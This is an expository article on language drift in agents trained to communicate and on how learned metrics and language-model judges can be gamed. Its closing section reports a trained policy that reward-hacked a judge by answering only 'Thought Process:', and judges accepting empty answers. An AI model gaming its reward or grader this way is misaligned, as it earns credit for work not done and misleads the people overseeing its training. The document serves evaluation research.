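# Gaming learned text metrics and language-model judges by optimizing text against them

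## Agent messages, language drift and the scores used to check them

A text metric is a program that assigns a number to a piece of text, usually by comparing it with one written by a person. Older metrics count the words the two texts share. Learned metrics, such as BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, pass the texts through a trained neural network. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade text. Researchers developed these scorers to evaluate machine translations, summaries and answers to questions, and on ordinary text the scores agree fairly well with human opinion. Gaming a scorer means producing text that earns a high score without having the quality the score is meant to measure. This can happen unintentionally, since any search procedure or training run that favours high-scoring text can produce such text.

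The gaming of automatic scores matters to developers who train software agents to talk to one another in a human language. Suppose a developer takes two language models pretrained on human text, makes one the speaker and the other the listener, and rewards both whenever the listener does the right thing. Because the reward depends only on the listener's action, "left" may slowly come to mean the right-hand door, or any door with a handle, without reducing the reward. This is an example of language drift, a shift in the form or meaning of a model's natural language while it trains for some other reward. A developer who wants people to be able to read the messages needs to check that the words have kept their meaning, and an automatic score is the cheapest check available. Most of the evidence about gamed scorers comes from translation and answer grading, and applying it to communicating agents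 is partly inference.

### A speaker, a listener and three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, built a small version of this setting. A speaker describes one of two pictures in a sentence, and a listener who sees the sentence and both pictures guesses which one was described. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess −1. The pictures come from a set of 10,000 synthetic scenes with about six human captions each, such as "Jenny is scared of the bear". Most of the speakers start from a captioning model trained on those captions, so their language is close to human English at first. They then learn from the listener's success while the listener is also learning.

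The researchers distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. For example, a speaker fine-tuned on the reward with no constraint on its language produced strings like "it is camping camping". Semantic drift is a loss of literal accuracy, as when another speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is a difference between the interpretation the agents need to succeed and the one a human reader would give the same message.

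Pragmatic drift is the hardest of these to detect. In one test game, the message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess. The trained listener still picked the right picture, perhaps because joint training had turned the phrase into a signal for a yellow hat or for darker pixels. The speaker in this experiment could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. Even so, in the version that left the most components free to change, the agent listener succeeded in 96% of games and human listeners in 88%. Even a perfect scorer would miss this drift if it only compared messages with human captions, because the messages are human captions and would get the top score.

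Drift also occurs in much larger models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports it in large language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that are new to them. Copies trained from different random seeds became less legible to each other. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) treats private protocols as a common result of task reward in multi-agent systems.

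### Why likelihood and word overlap gave way to learned scorers

Early drift studies used simple instruments. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, a review of the field, lists BLEU (a word-overlap score), negative log-likelihood and cosine similarity among the usual ones. Likelihood here means the probability that a language model assigns to the message, word by word:

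$$\log p(m) = \sum_{t} \log p(m_t \mid m_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is the $t$-th word and $m_{<t}$ are the words before it. It works well on gross breakdown. The speaker behind "camping camping" averaged −442 on this measure, against about −9 for the plain captioning model.

Likelihood measures how ordinary a sentence is, and a wrong sentence can be ordinary. "Take the left door" and "take the right door" should be about equally likely. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) added likelihood to their agents' reward and found that it reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve the correspondence in meaning. The agents also overused common grammatical words. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore used a second likelihood, from a model that also has the target picture as input. This helps detect some semantic drift, but it ignores the other picture, so it misses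 the failure of "Mike has a hat", which depends on that picture.

Word-overlap metrics compare a message with a human-written reference text. BLEU calculates the fraction of the message's n-grams (runs of one, two, three or four words) that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean across the four lengths, and penalizes very short messages. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, also measures n-gram overlap. These metrics take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they misjudge paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Counts over short runs of words are also only weakly sensitive to word order, so swapping cause and effect in a long sentence lowers the score only slightly.

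In the door example, checking agents' messages by overlap would penalize a harmless rewording and pass a reversed instruction. The correct instruction is "take the left door". The reversed version, "take the right door", shares three of its four words and one of its three word pairs with it. "Use the door on your left" gives the correct instruction, but only three of its six words and none of its five word pairs match.

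The case for learned scorers rests mainly on an annual competition, the metrics task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares automatic scores with human ratings of the same translations. The usual measure of agreement is a form of Kendall's tau. For pairs of translations where raters preferred one, it is the number of pairs the metric orders as the raters did, minus the number it does not, divided by the total. For English-to-German translations from 2019, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, report 0.248 for BLEU, 0.363 for BERTScore and 0.427 for the best version of their own metric, also called COMET. This means that BLEU orders about 62% of pairs as the raters did, BERTScore 68% and COMET 71%.

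That is a real improvement, but more than a quarter of the pairs are still in the wrong order. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of these errors. The competition keeps only pairs whose human scores differ by more than 25 points, but Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, note that the organizers considered the 2018 and 2019 test sets noisy. On the cleaner 2017 set of translations into English, they measured an average tau of 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU, 0.580 for BERTScore with its stronger encoder and 0.625 for BLEURT.

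### How the scorers compute their numbers

BERTScore replaces exact word matches with graded ones. A pretrained language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector that reflects its context, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. The program scales every vector to length one, which makes the inner product of two vectors equal to their cosine similarity. It then finds, for each token in one sentence, the most similar token in the other. Let the reference have $K$ tokens and the text under test $L$ tokens, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the reference and token $j$ of the text. Recall $R$, precision $P$ and the combined score $F_1$ are then:

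$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j}\, s_{ij} \qquad P=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\max_{i}\, s_{ij} \qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall falls when the message leaves out something in the reference, and precision falls when it adds something the reference lacks. The matching is greedy, meaning each token is paired with its best match even if another token has already been paired with it.

Suppose the reference is "take the left door" and the message is "take the right door". The similarities here are invented for illustration. "Take", "the" and "door" each match the same word in the other sentence with a similarity of 0.98, a little under 1 because one word of the context has changed. "Left" matches "right" with 0.90, which is plausible because the two words occur in nearly the same contexts and models of this kind learn from contexts. Recall is then (0.98 + 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.96.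 The matches are the same in the other direction, so precision and $F_1$ are also 0.96, even though the message sends the listener through the wrong door.

Zhang and colleagues offer two options that would change this figure. One gives rare words more weight, using inverse document frequency (idf), a measure of how few of the reference sentences contain a word. If "left" and "right" each counted three times as much as the other words, another invented value, the score would drop to 0.94. The other option rescales the scores, because raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range. The researchers form a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences, take their average score $b$ as a floor, and report $(F_1-b)/(1-b)$. With an invented floor of 0.85, the reversed instruction gets 0.73. That looks less reassuring, but rescaling applies the same linear function to every score, so the ranking doesn't change.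 A faithful rewording with a raw score of 0.93 would still rank below the reversal.

Nobody fitted BERTScore to human ratings; it takes its vectors from a model built for other purposes. BLEURT and COMET do use ratings. Sellam and colleagues feed the reference and the candidate together into BERT, a pretrained language model, take the single vector that summarizes the pair, and put a linear layer on top to predict the human rating:

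$$\hat{y} = W\mathbf{v} + b$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the human rating. Because there are typically only a few thousand rated examples, the researchers first train the model on about 6.5 million synthetic pairs. They make each pair by taking a sentence from Wikipedia and either masking some words and having a language model fill them in, translating the sentence into another language and back, or deleting words at random. For each pair, the model learns to predict several easily computed signals, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and whether one sentence logically follows from the other.

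COMET was built for translation, and its input has a third part, the source text. An encoder that covers many languages turns the source, the candidate and the reference separately into vectors $s$, $h$ and $r$. The program then combines them into one long vector,

$$[\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so that the products and differences bring out where the texts diverge. A small network maps this vector to a predicted rating. Rei and colleagues trained versions on different kinds of human judgement. One uses the amount of editing a person needed to repair the translation; another uses MQM, a scheme in which annotators mark individual errors and weight them by severity, here 1 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical. A third version learns from rankings. It adjusts the encoder until the better of two translations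 lies closer to the source and the reference than the worse one does, and then scores a new translation by its distance from both.

A regression of this kind summarizes past ratings, so it can be trusted only for texts similar to those that people rated. Sellam and colleagues note that, as translation improves, a metric fitted to ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. Agent messages that have drifted could differ from the training data much more than 2019 translations differ from those of 2015, since no rater graded messages that use "tree" to mean the ground.

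Translations can be compared with reference translations, and messages in the picture game with captions, but when an agent writes a new message in a new situation, there is usually no human-written reference. Quality estimation needs no reference because it compares the output with the source alone. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Google's MetricX family of metrics that accepts the source, the reference or both. Its developers trained it first on overall quality ratings and then on a mixture of those with MQM ratings. In both stages they added synthetic examples because they had to teach the metric to mark down known failures, such as a fluent translation unrelated to the source or one that leaves part of it out. Google entered a successor, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), in the 2025 competition. To use such a metric on agents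 without a reference, a developer would have to write out what the speaker observed or intended and use that as the source. Ratings of translations cannot show whether the metric would give sensible scores for such a pair.

BARTScore takes another route to a number. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, reason that a good text should be easy to generate from its reference, or the reference from it, and they use the probabilities of BART, a pretrained model that maps one text to another. In the averaged form given in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022), the score of a message $y$ with $N$ tokens, given a reference $r$, is:

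$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, r)$$

What BARTScore measures depends on which text is generated from which. Generating the message from the source tests faithfulness, generating it from the reference tests precision, and generating the reference from the message tests recall. The mean of precision and recall is the overall score. In the researchers' comparisons, BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 settings.

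BARTScore is more likely than BERTScore to register a reversed instruction, because a model with "take the left door" in its input may assign "right" a low probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives the expected word a probability of 0.9 at every position and gives "right" 0.2. In a message of four tokens, the reversal lowers the average log-probability from −0.11 to −0.48. In a message of forty tokens, it lowers the average by less than 0.04, about as much as a slightly unusual choice of words would. Both BERTScore and BARTScore average over tokens, so one decisive word has little effect on the score of a long message.

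A language-model judge dispenses with a fixed formula. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the arrangement as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

in which $x$ is the text under evaluation, $C$ is the context, mostly the prompt with the instructions, $\oplus$ joins them, and the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$ is whatever the model then generates. A judge may give a score, for instance from 1 to 10 for accuracy and helpfulness. It may state a preference between two texts, with or without the option of a tie. It may also answer yes or no, for example on whether an article supports a sentence or whether an answer matches a known one. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that judges agree with people better on preferences than on scores, and they warn that small changes to the prompt can change the result.

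The yes/no form suits agent messages because the developer can ask whether the message gives the same instruction as the reference. Judges are attractive because a capable model will very probably answer "no" for the two doors, where BERTScore might give 0.96. But the formula also shows that the judge receives the text and the instructions for evaluating it in one input, so whoever writes the text writes part of what the judge responds to. Vector-based metrics do not have this weakness in the same form.

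### How a score becomes a target

The agreement figures given so far all come from texts that translation systems produced before anyone applied the metric to them. The situation changes when the score influences which texts are produced. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) points out that developers already use metrics as training objectives and to choose among possible outputs, so the metrics will inevitably be applied to texts unlike those of existing systems.

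The simplest way to choose texts by score is best-of-$n$ selection. A developer draws $n$ texts from a model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. Lazaridou and colleagues used a related method in their game. Some of their speakers drew 20 captions from a fixed captioning model, and a separate component, trained on the listener's reward, chose among them. The larger $n$ is, the more strongly best-of-$n$ selects for the score. The strength of such selection, whether by sampling, search or training, is called optimization pressure.

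In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over the texts it may produce. The policy generates a text, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward texts more probable. After many rounds, the policy produces high-reward texts without a separate selection step, including some so rare under the original model that no best-of-n sample of realistic size would have contained them.

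A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of texts from the policy for each prompt. In the basic form, a text's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes texts with rewards above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. Because the group's mean serves as the baseline, GRPO does not need a second network to estimate the expected reward. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to speak as film characters. One of their four training rewards is a learned metric, the BERTScore $F_1$ between the model's line and a reference line, and they used a language-model judge for the final evaluation.

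Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small scoring error into a large advantage, as the door example shows. If a group contains the reversed instruction, with its BERTScore of 0.96, and three faithful rewordings with invented scores of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, the mean is 0.93 and the standard deviation is about 0.019. The reversal therefore gets an advantage of about +1.6, and the rewordings get about 0, −0.5 and −1.1. A scoring error of 0.03, which would be easy to miss in a table of results, has produced the strongest signal in the group. An exact copy of the reference would score 1.00 and get the largest advantage instead, so the danger is greatest when the policy seldom produces the reference wording, as is normal for an agent that has no access to the reference.

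Developers usually restrain such training with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the policy $\pi$ with the model from which training started, $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y)-\log \pi_0(y)\big]$$

Training then maximizes the reward minus this quantity times a chosen coefficient. The resulting penalty is large for a policy that puts much probability on texts that were very unlikely under the starting model, such as strings like "camping camping". In the picture game, the penalty did limit structural and semantic drift. However, like the related likelihood measures, it is based on the probability of words. If the starting model gave "left" and "right" about equal probability in a given situation, a policy that settles on the wrong one receives a very small penalty.

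Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The law is not quantitative, but a developer needs to know how often a given scorer accepts a changed meaning and how much selection it takes before such texts score highest. The agreement figures from WMT don't provide either number. A BERTScore of 0.96 is decent evidence that a message resembles its reference in meaning if the message wasn't selected or optimized for that score. The same score on the best of a thousand candidates, or on the output of a policy trained for BERTScore, may come from a faithful message or from a text on which the scorer errs, since selection favours both. Developers therefore need to test whether a high score still indicates preserved meaning when texts are chosen for that score.

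## Testing a learned metric with altered sentences

Before relying on a metric, a developer can test it by altering a sentence, asking people how much worse the alteration made it, and comparing their answers with the change in score. Sai, Dixit and colleagues tested 25 metrics this way in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), across six tasks including translation, summarization and dialogue. They wrote 34 templates for altering a text. One swaps names, changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". Others make harmless changes, such as "we're" for "we are", that should barely affect the score. For several templates, the metrics' scores didn't match people's judgments.

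Let $m$ be the metric's score and $h$ the human rating, both rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, because metrics use very different ranges. For an original sentence $x$ and an altered version $x'$, the comparison is:

$$g=\big[m(x)-m(x')\big]-\big[h(x)-h(x')\big]$$

If $g$ is positive, the score fell further than the human rating, so the metric penalizes the change too much. If $g$ is negative, the metric rates the altered sentence too highly.

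When training on the score, the sign of $g$ matters more than its size. If the metric over-penalizes "use the door on your left", the agent stops using that wording, and its messages become more monotonous but still name the correct door. But the agent can earn reward by sending the listener the wrong way if the metric over-rates "take the right door". Because an optimizer can exploit only over-rating, a test that finds only over-penalizing is weak evidence about whether anyone can game the score.

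### A search for over-penalized translations

Huang and Baldwin ran an automated version of the test on BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. They started from 19,000 German-to-English translations by systems in the WMT competitions of 2012, 2017 and 2022. They altered the translations with four search programs, rather than templates, that try out changes and keep those that lower the score. A change counted if the score fell by more than one standard deviation while the sentence stayed reasonably fluent, as measured with the language model GPT-2. The searches produced 102,176 such sentences. The table shows the share of translations for which each search succeeded, as a range over the three years.

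| Search program | What it changes | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | Masks words and has a language model fill the gaps | 99% | 99–100% | 20–21% |
| Faster Genetic | Replaces words with similar ones | 71–76% | 75–80% | 12% |
| Input Reduction | Deletes words | 38–44% | 31–34% | 50–53% |
| DeepWordBug | Changes characters | 7–11% | 7–12% | 10–18% |

A large drop in a metric's score is an error only if human ratings drop less. Ten fluent English speakers therefore rated 2,800 pairs of original and altered sentences for how fully each version expressed the meaning of the reference. In one pair, the translation "I don't have an oven, just a large pot" became "just a large casserole". The human rating fell by 0.95 standard deviations and COMET's score by 2.44, so $g$ is about 1.5. The raters saw both versions side by side with the changed words highlighted, which the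 researchers expected to exaggerate the human drop and so make over-penalizing harder to detect. The metric's drop was significantly larger than the human drop in 25 of the 36 combinations of three metrics, three years and four search programs.

This shows that over-penalized sentences are easy to find, but not how common they are. The searches kept only sentences whose metric score had already fallen a long way, and there was no such selection on the human ratings. Because every search pushed the score down, the test also provides no evidence about overestimation, which Huang and Baldwin call a very different behaviour.

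In a result that does bear on training, the two searches that rewrite words lowered the metrics' correlation with human ratings on the 2022 translations, by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. The researchers think this is because both metrics learned from ratings of earlier, weaker translations. A small edit to a good translation was enough to take it outside the range where the metric was reliable.

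### Who checks that the meaning stayed the same?

The search programs come from research on text classifiers. An attack on a classifier of film reviews is fair only if the altered review still expresses the same opinion, and researchers usually enforce this with a second model that measures how similar the two versions are. Huang and Baldwin point out that this check becomes circular when the target is a metric, because the metric is itself a model of similarity. If the second model rates two sentences as nearly identical and the metric gives them very different scores, one of the models is wrong, but the comparison cannot show which. Huang and Baldwin therefore dropped the similarity check in their main experiment and used human ratings.

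They also tried a test that needs no raters. BERTScore can compare any two sentences, so they searched for altered translations that it rates as very close to the original but clearly worse than the original when compared with the reference. In one case, the search added the word "good" to "a lot of Latin American ingredients". BERTScore fell by 0.27 standard deviations when the altered sentence was compared with the original and by 0.40 when it was compared with the reference. Such contradictions were rare. The most successful search found them for 5.78% of the translations from one year, and the character-level search found none. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, because BERTScore would also pass if it were consistently wrong, for example by always treating "left" and "right" as near-equivalents.

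In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) show how misleading the results can be without a human check. They took 440 German-to-English translations that every metric in their study placed in its top third, and used three attack programs to try to push the scores into the bottom third. Two of the programs succeeded most often against metrics trained on human ratings, less often against metrics that match word vectors, such as BERTScore, and least often against word-overlap metrics, such as BLEU. The third program, which had stricter limits on similarity and grammar, rarely succeeded against any metric.

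The researchers examined 240 of the successful attacks by hand and judged that only about 9% had preserved the meaning. The three annotators agreed fairly well on whether the meaning had changed, though not on how much. A typical attack turned "It is simply too early for that" into "It is simply too after for that", and a metric should give the second sentence a low score. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how strongly each family of metrics reacts to damaged sentences. Because a strong reaction is desirable, the ranking is not a good reason to return to word overlap.

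### Negations, names, numbers and omissions

To find over-rating, a tester has to damage a text's meaning on purpose and check whether the score stays high. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) started with human-written texts and added one kind of error at a time by negating sentences, replacing them with irrelevant ones, switching their order, or cutting off the end. A metric failed if the damaged set did not score below the original set, or if the score did not keep falling as the damage increased.

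The metrics passed most of these tests, but several failed on truncation. When the researchers cut the ends off news summaries, BERTScore's $F_1$ did not fall. Recall fell, but precision rose enough to offset this, perhaps because different people's summaries of an article overlap most at the beginning. On single translated sentences, where the text and the reference were nearly the same, truncation lowered every metric's score. Developers whose agents send long messages therefore have reason to check recall separately, since an agent that leaves out the second half of an instruction may not score any lower on $F_1$.

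He and colleagues also found that UniEval, a trained metric for summaries, scored a text that summarized nothing above human-written summaries. UniEval estimates the probability that the answer to a question such as "Is this a coherent summary?" is yes. The researchers replaced the summary with a line that only described itself as coherent, consistent and relevant. The line received an overall score of 0.905, against 0.864 for the human-written summaries. Its score on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was 0.126, against 0.286 for the human-written summaries.

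Passing one of these tests means only that the damaged texts scored lower on average, and a tiny drop is enough. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, set a harder task. For each reference they prepared a paraphrase that keeps the meaning in different words, and a near-copy with one serious error. One reference reports that trade has grown to "more than $100 billion a year". The paraphrase writes out "one hundred billion dollars", and the near-copy has "$814 billion". A sound metric $m$ should satisfy:

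$$m(\text{reference},\ \text{paraphrase}) > m(\text{reference},\ \text{near-copy with error})$$

The door example is a triple of the same sort, with "use the door on your left" as the paraphrase and "take the right door" as the near-copy. The next table shows how often each metric scored the paraphrase above the near-copy, averaged over nine kinds of error in meaning, including negations, omissions and wrong names, numbers or pronouns. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows each metric's correlation with human ratings of ordinary translations.

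| Metric | Paraphrase ranked first | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27% | 0.38 |
| BERTScore | 61% | 0.62 |
| COMET | 67% | 0.68 |
| BARTScore ($F$ version) | 78% | 0.59 |
| BLEURT | 80% | 0.71 |
| Inference model | 92% | 0.44 |

BLEU belongs to the family of metrics that Leiter and colleagues found hardest to attack, but it preferred the false sentence almost three times out of four. Most of the standard metrics did worst on names, numbers and pronouns. BLEURT and COMET were much better at omissions and additions. The inference model in the last row is a classifier trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Chen and Eger used the probability that the reference and the candidate each follow from the other. This model was the best at this task but among the worst at matching human ratings of ordinary translations, so agreement with people on ordinary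 text is a poor guide to whether a metric catches a single decisive error. Averaging a standard metric's score with the inference model's, with 20–30% of the weight on the inference model, improved on the original metrics at both tasks.

The test's design strongly affects the result. Chen and Eger note that a study from the same year reported accuracies above 95% for similar metrics. That study compared a translation with a damaged version of it, so the metric only had to detect the damage. When the damaged version is compared with a paraphrase instead, the metric must also score a faithful sentence well despite its different wording. This harder comparison resembles the earlier GRPO example, in which the reversed instruction outscored three faithful rewordings. Over-penalizing can therefore be harmful, because marking down faithful rewordings can leave a false near-copy with the highest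 score.

### Newer metrics

The scores above are history. They describe versions of the metrics from 2022 or earlier, and developers have since trained replacements such as MetricX-24.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer metrics with 1,031 harmful edits and 334 acceptable ones, all checked by people trained in Classical Chinese. MetricX-24 did best overall, and its scores responded clearly to swapped pronouns and to missing subjects or objects. No metric reliably caught a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke". However, the researchers standardized each metric's score changes before analysing them, so an apparent rise may only be a smaller drop than is usual for that metric. It is safest to conclude only that errors of tense and title lower scores little compared with other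 errors.

Names are still a weak point, though the best recent evidence is indirect. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) altered the reference, left the translation unchanged, and counted how often the score rose. People almost always preferred the unaltered references. Adding or removing a negation raised the score in only 7% of segments for xCOMET-XXL, a large successor to COMET, and in 4% for MetricX-24-XXL. Swapping a few names raised it in 38% and 30%. If a metric ignored names completely, its score would change slightly at random and rise in about half the segments, so these figures suggest that both metrics react weakly to names.

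These results call for caution, partly because the source text in this design still agrees with the translation, whereas an agent's false message would contradict its source. Metrics that take the source as input may handle the two cases differently. The study also reports that swapping names raised chrF, a metric based on shared runs of characters, by 43 points on average. This is hard to explain, because putting wrong names into a reference should reduce its overlap with a correct translation. Any error in the name-swapping data would also affect the figures for the newer metrics. The general finding does have support from earlier tests by Avramidis and Macketanz, cited in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), in which strong metrics performed poorly on names, measurement units and dates.

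Both 2026 experiments with edited text found that learned metrics can fail to penalize text in the wrong language, a weakness the older English-only tests could not reveal. When Kim and colleagues replaced the reference with a sentence in an unrelated language, the score rose in 12% of segments for xCOMET-XXL and 14% for MetricX-24-XXL, while chrF detected nearly every case. In the Classical Chinese tests, MetricX-24 also failed to penalize output in modern Chinese instead of English. Both groups suspect the cause is the multilingual models on which the metrics are built, which represent sentences with the same meaning similarly in any language. Agents' messages might therefore drift into another language, or a mixture of several, and still score well when people can no longer read them.

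Learned metrics also overrate translations that no one has altered. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports that, on translations of social-media posts, xCOMET gave high scores to poor translations in 29.36% of its validation samples. Cultural errors were over-represented among these overrated translations. Translations with more severe errors received higher scores on average, which the paper attributes to literal translations that stay close to the source wording but miss the intended meaning.

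### Alterations nobody tried

A developer could run the same kind of test on agents' messages by collecting a few hundred, writing two versions of each, one that faithfully rewords it and one that changes a single word to reverse its meaning, and counting how often the scorer rates the reversal higher. The result would apply only to reversals. Even if the scorer made no mistakes in 300 trials, its true error rate on such messages could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a policy could find many errors over many thousands of training samples.

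The larger gap is the alterations that the test leaves out. He and colleagues warn that a metric that passes all their tests may still have blind spots. Templates cover the errors that someone thought of, mostly ones that translators and summarizers already make. Automated searches go further, but the ones described here stayed close to an existing sentence and looked for changes that lowered its score. Agents in training could drift in ways that neither method covers. For example, an agent might use "tree" for the ground in every message, a private convention that tests of single edits were not designed to detect. In the game with "Mike has a hat", the sentence stayed the same and only the listener's interpretation of it changed.

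A policy in training also doesn't have to stay near a sensible sentence. When researchers trained translation models to maximize BLEURT, the models learned to produce universal outputs, which are sentences that score highly whatever the reference. A test set made by changing negations, names and numbers would not have included them.

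## Testing a language-model judge with empty answers and added phrases

Testing a metric with altered sentences requires human raters. A developer can test a judge without them by using text that deserves no credit whatever the reference is. The developer submits the same worthless text as the answer to every question in a set with known answers, then counts how often the judge accepts it. In the door example, the reference would be "take the left door", and the worthless text might be a full stop, or "Here is the instruction:" with nothing after it.

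The share of these answers that the judge accepts is its false-positive rate for that text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic answer checkers, uses $r^*$ for whether an answer is really correct and $\tilde r$ for the checker's verdict. The rates of false positives and false negatives are then:

$$\rho^+=P(\tilde r=1\mid r^*=0) \qquad \rho^-=P(\tilde r=0\mid r^*=1)$$

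If the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, a correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, a gap of $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With invented rates of $\rho^+ = 2\%$ and $\rho^- = 8\%$, the gap is 0.90, so correct answers still earn much more. But if the judge accepts one particular wrong answer 90% of the time, a policy that always gives that answer earns 0.90 per question, almost as much as the 0.92 earned by a policy that solves every question. An average over ordinary wrong answers would hide this exception, so an audit has to report the acceptance rate for each kind of worthless text.

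### A judge that accepted "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an exception of this kind by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions with reference answers. The larger Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each response matched the reference, and a match earned a reward of 1. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, despite a KL penalty in the training.

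The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the others with a similar opening, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

To find out whether other judges had the same flaw, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten answers with no content. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They gave each judge a question, one of these answers and the reference answer. They told general-purpose models to reply YES or NO, and to reply NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete.

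The questions came from five benchmarks. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning. The other three cover grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), high-school mathematics (MATH) and competition mathematics (AIME). The table shows how often six of the judges accepted an empty answer, averaged over the ten empty answers.

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
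|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

The results depend heavily on the questions. Claude 4 had the lowest false-positive rate of the six on Multi-subject RLVR, below 1%, but on MATH and AIME it did worse than GPT-4o and accepted a blank space more than half the time. An audit of a judge of agents' messages should therefore use references from the agents' own task.

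Comparing the judges with people on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem. On 500 real responses, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human verdicts was 0.88 and GPT-4o's was 0.90, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Yet across the five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty answers and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

Secondary accounts sometimes overstate the result. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, lists GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 4 among the models with rates as high as 80–90%. In the original data, their highest rates were 53.6%, 37.3% and 57.7%, respectively, and only open models exceeded 80%.

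### Model size, reasoning, voting and the question

Zhao and colleagues compared seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger judges were not safer. The smallest accepted the fewest empty answers, but it barely agreed with human verdicts (kappa 0.10). The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 72-billion model accepted more empty answers than the 14-billion one but agreed with people no better. This pattern comes from one model family. The two LLaMA3 judges, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had similarly high average false-positive rates of 76.9% and 80.6%.

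The researchers noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the problem itself and then compared the reference with its own solution instead of the submitted one, which may explain why a capable model would accept a colon as a solution. In those cases, a YES means only that the reference is right. They suspect that large models tend to do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge with only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 0% on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

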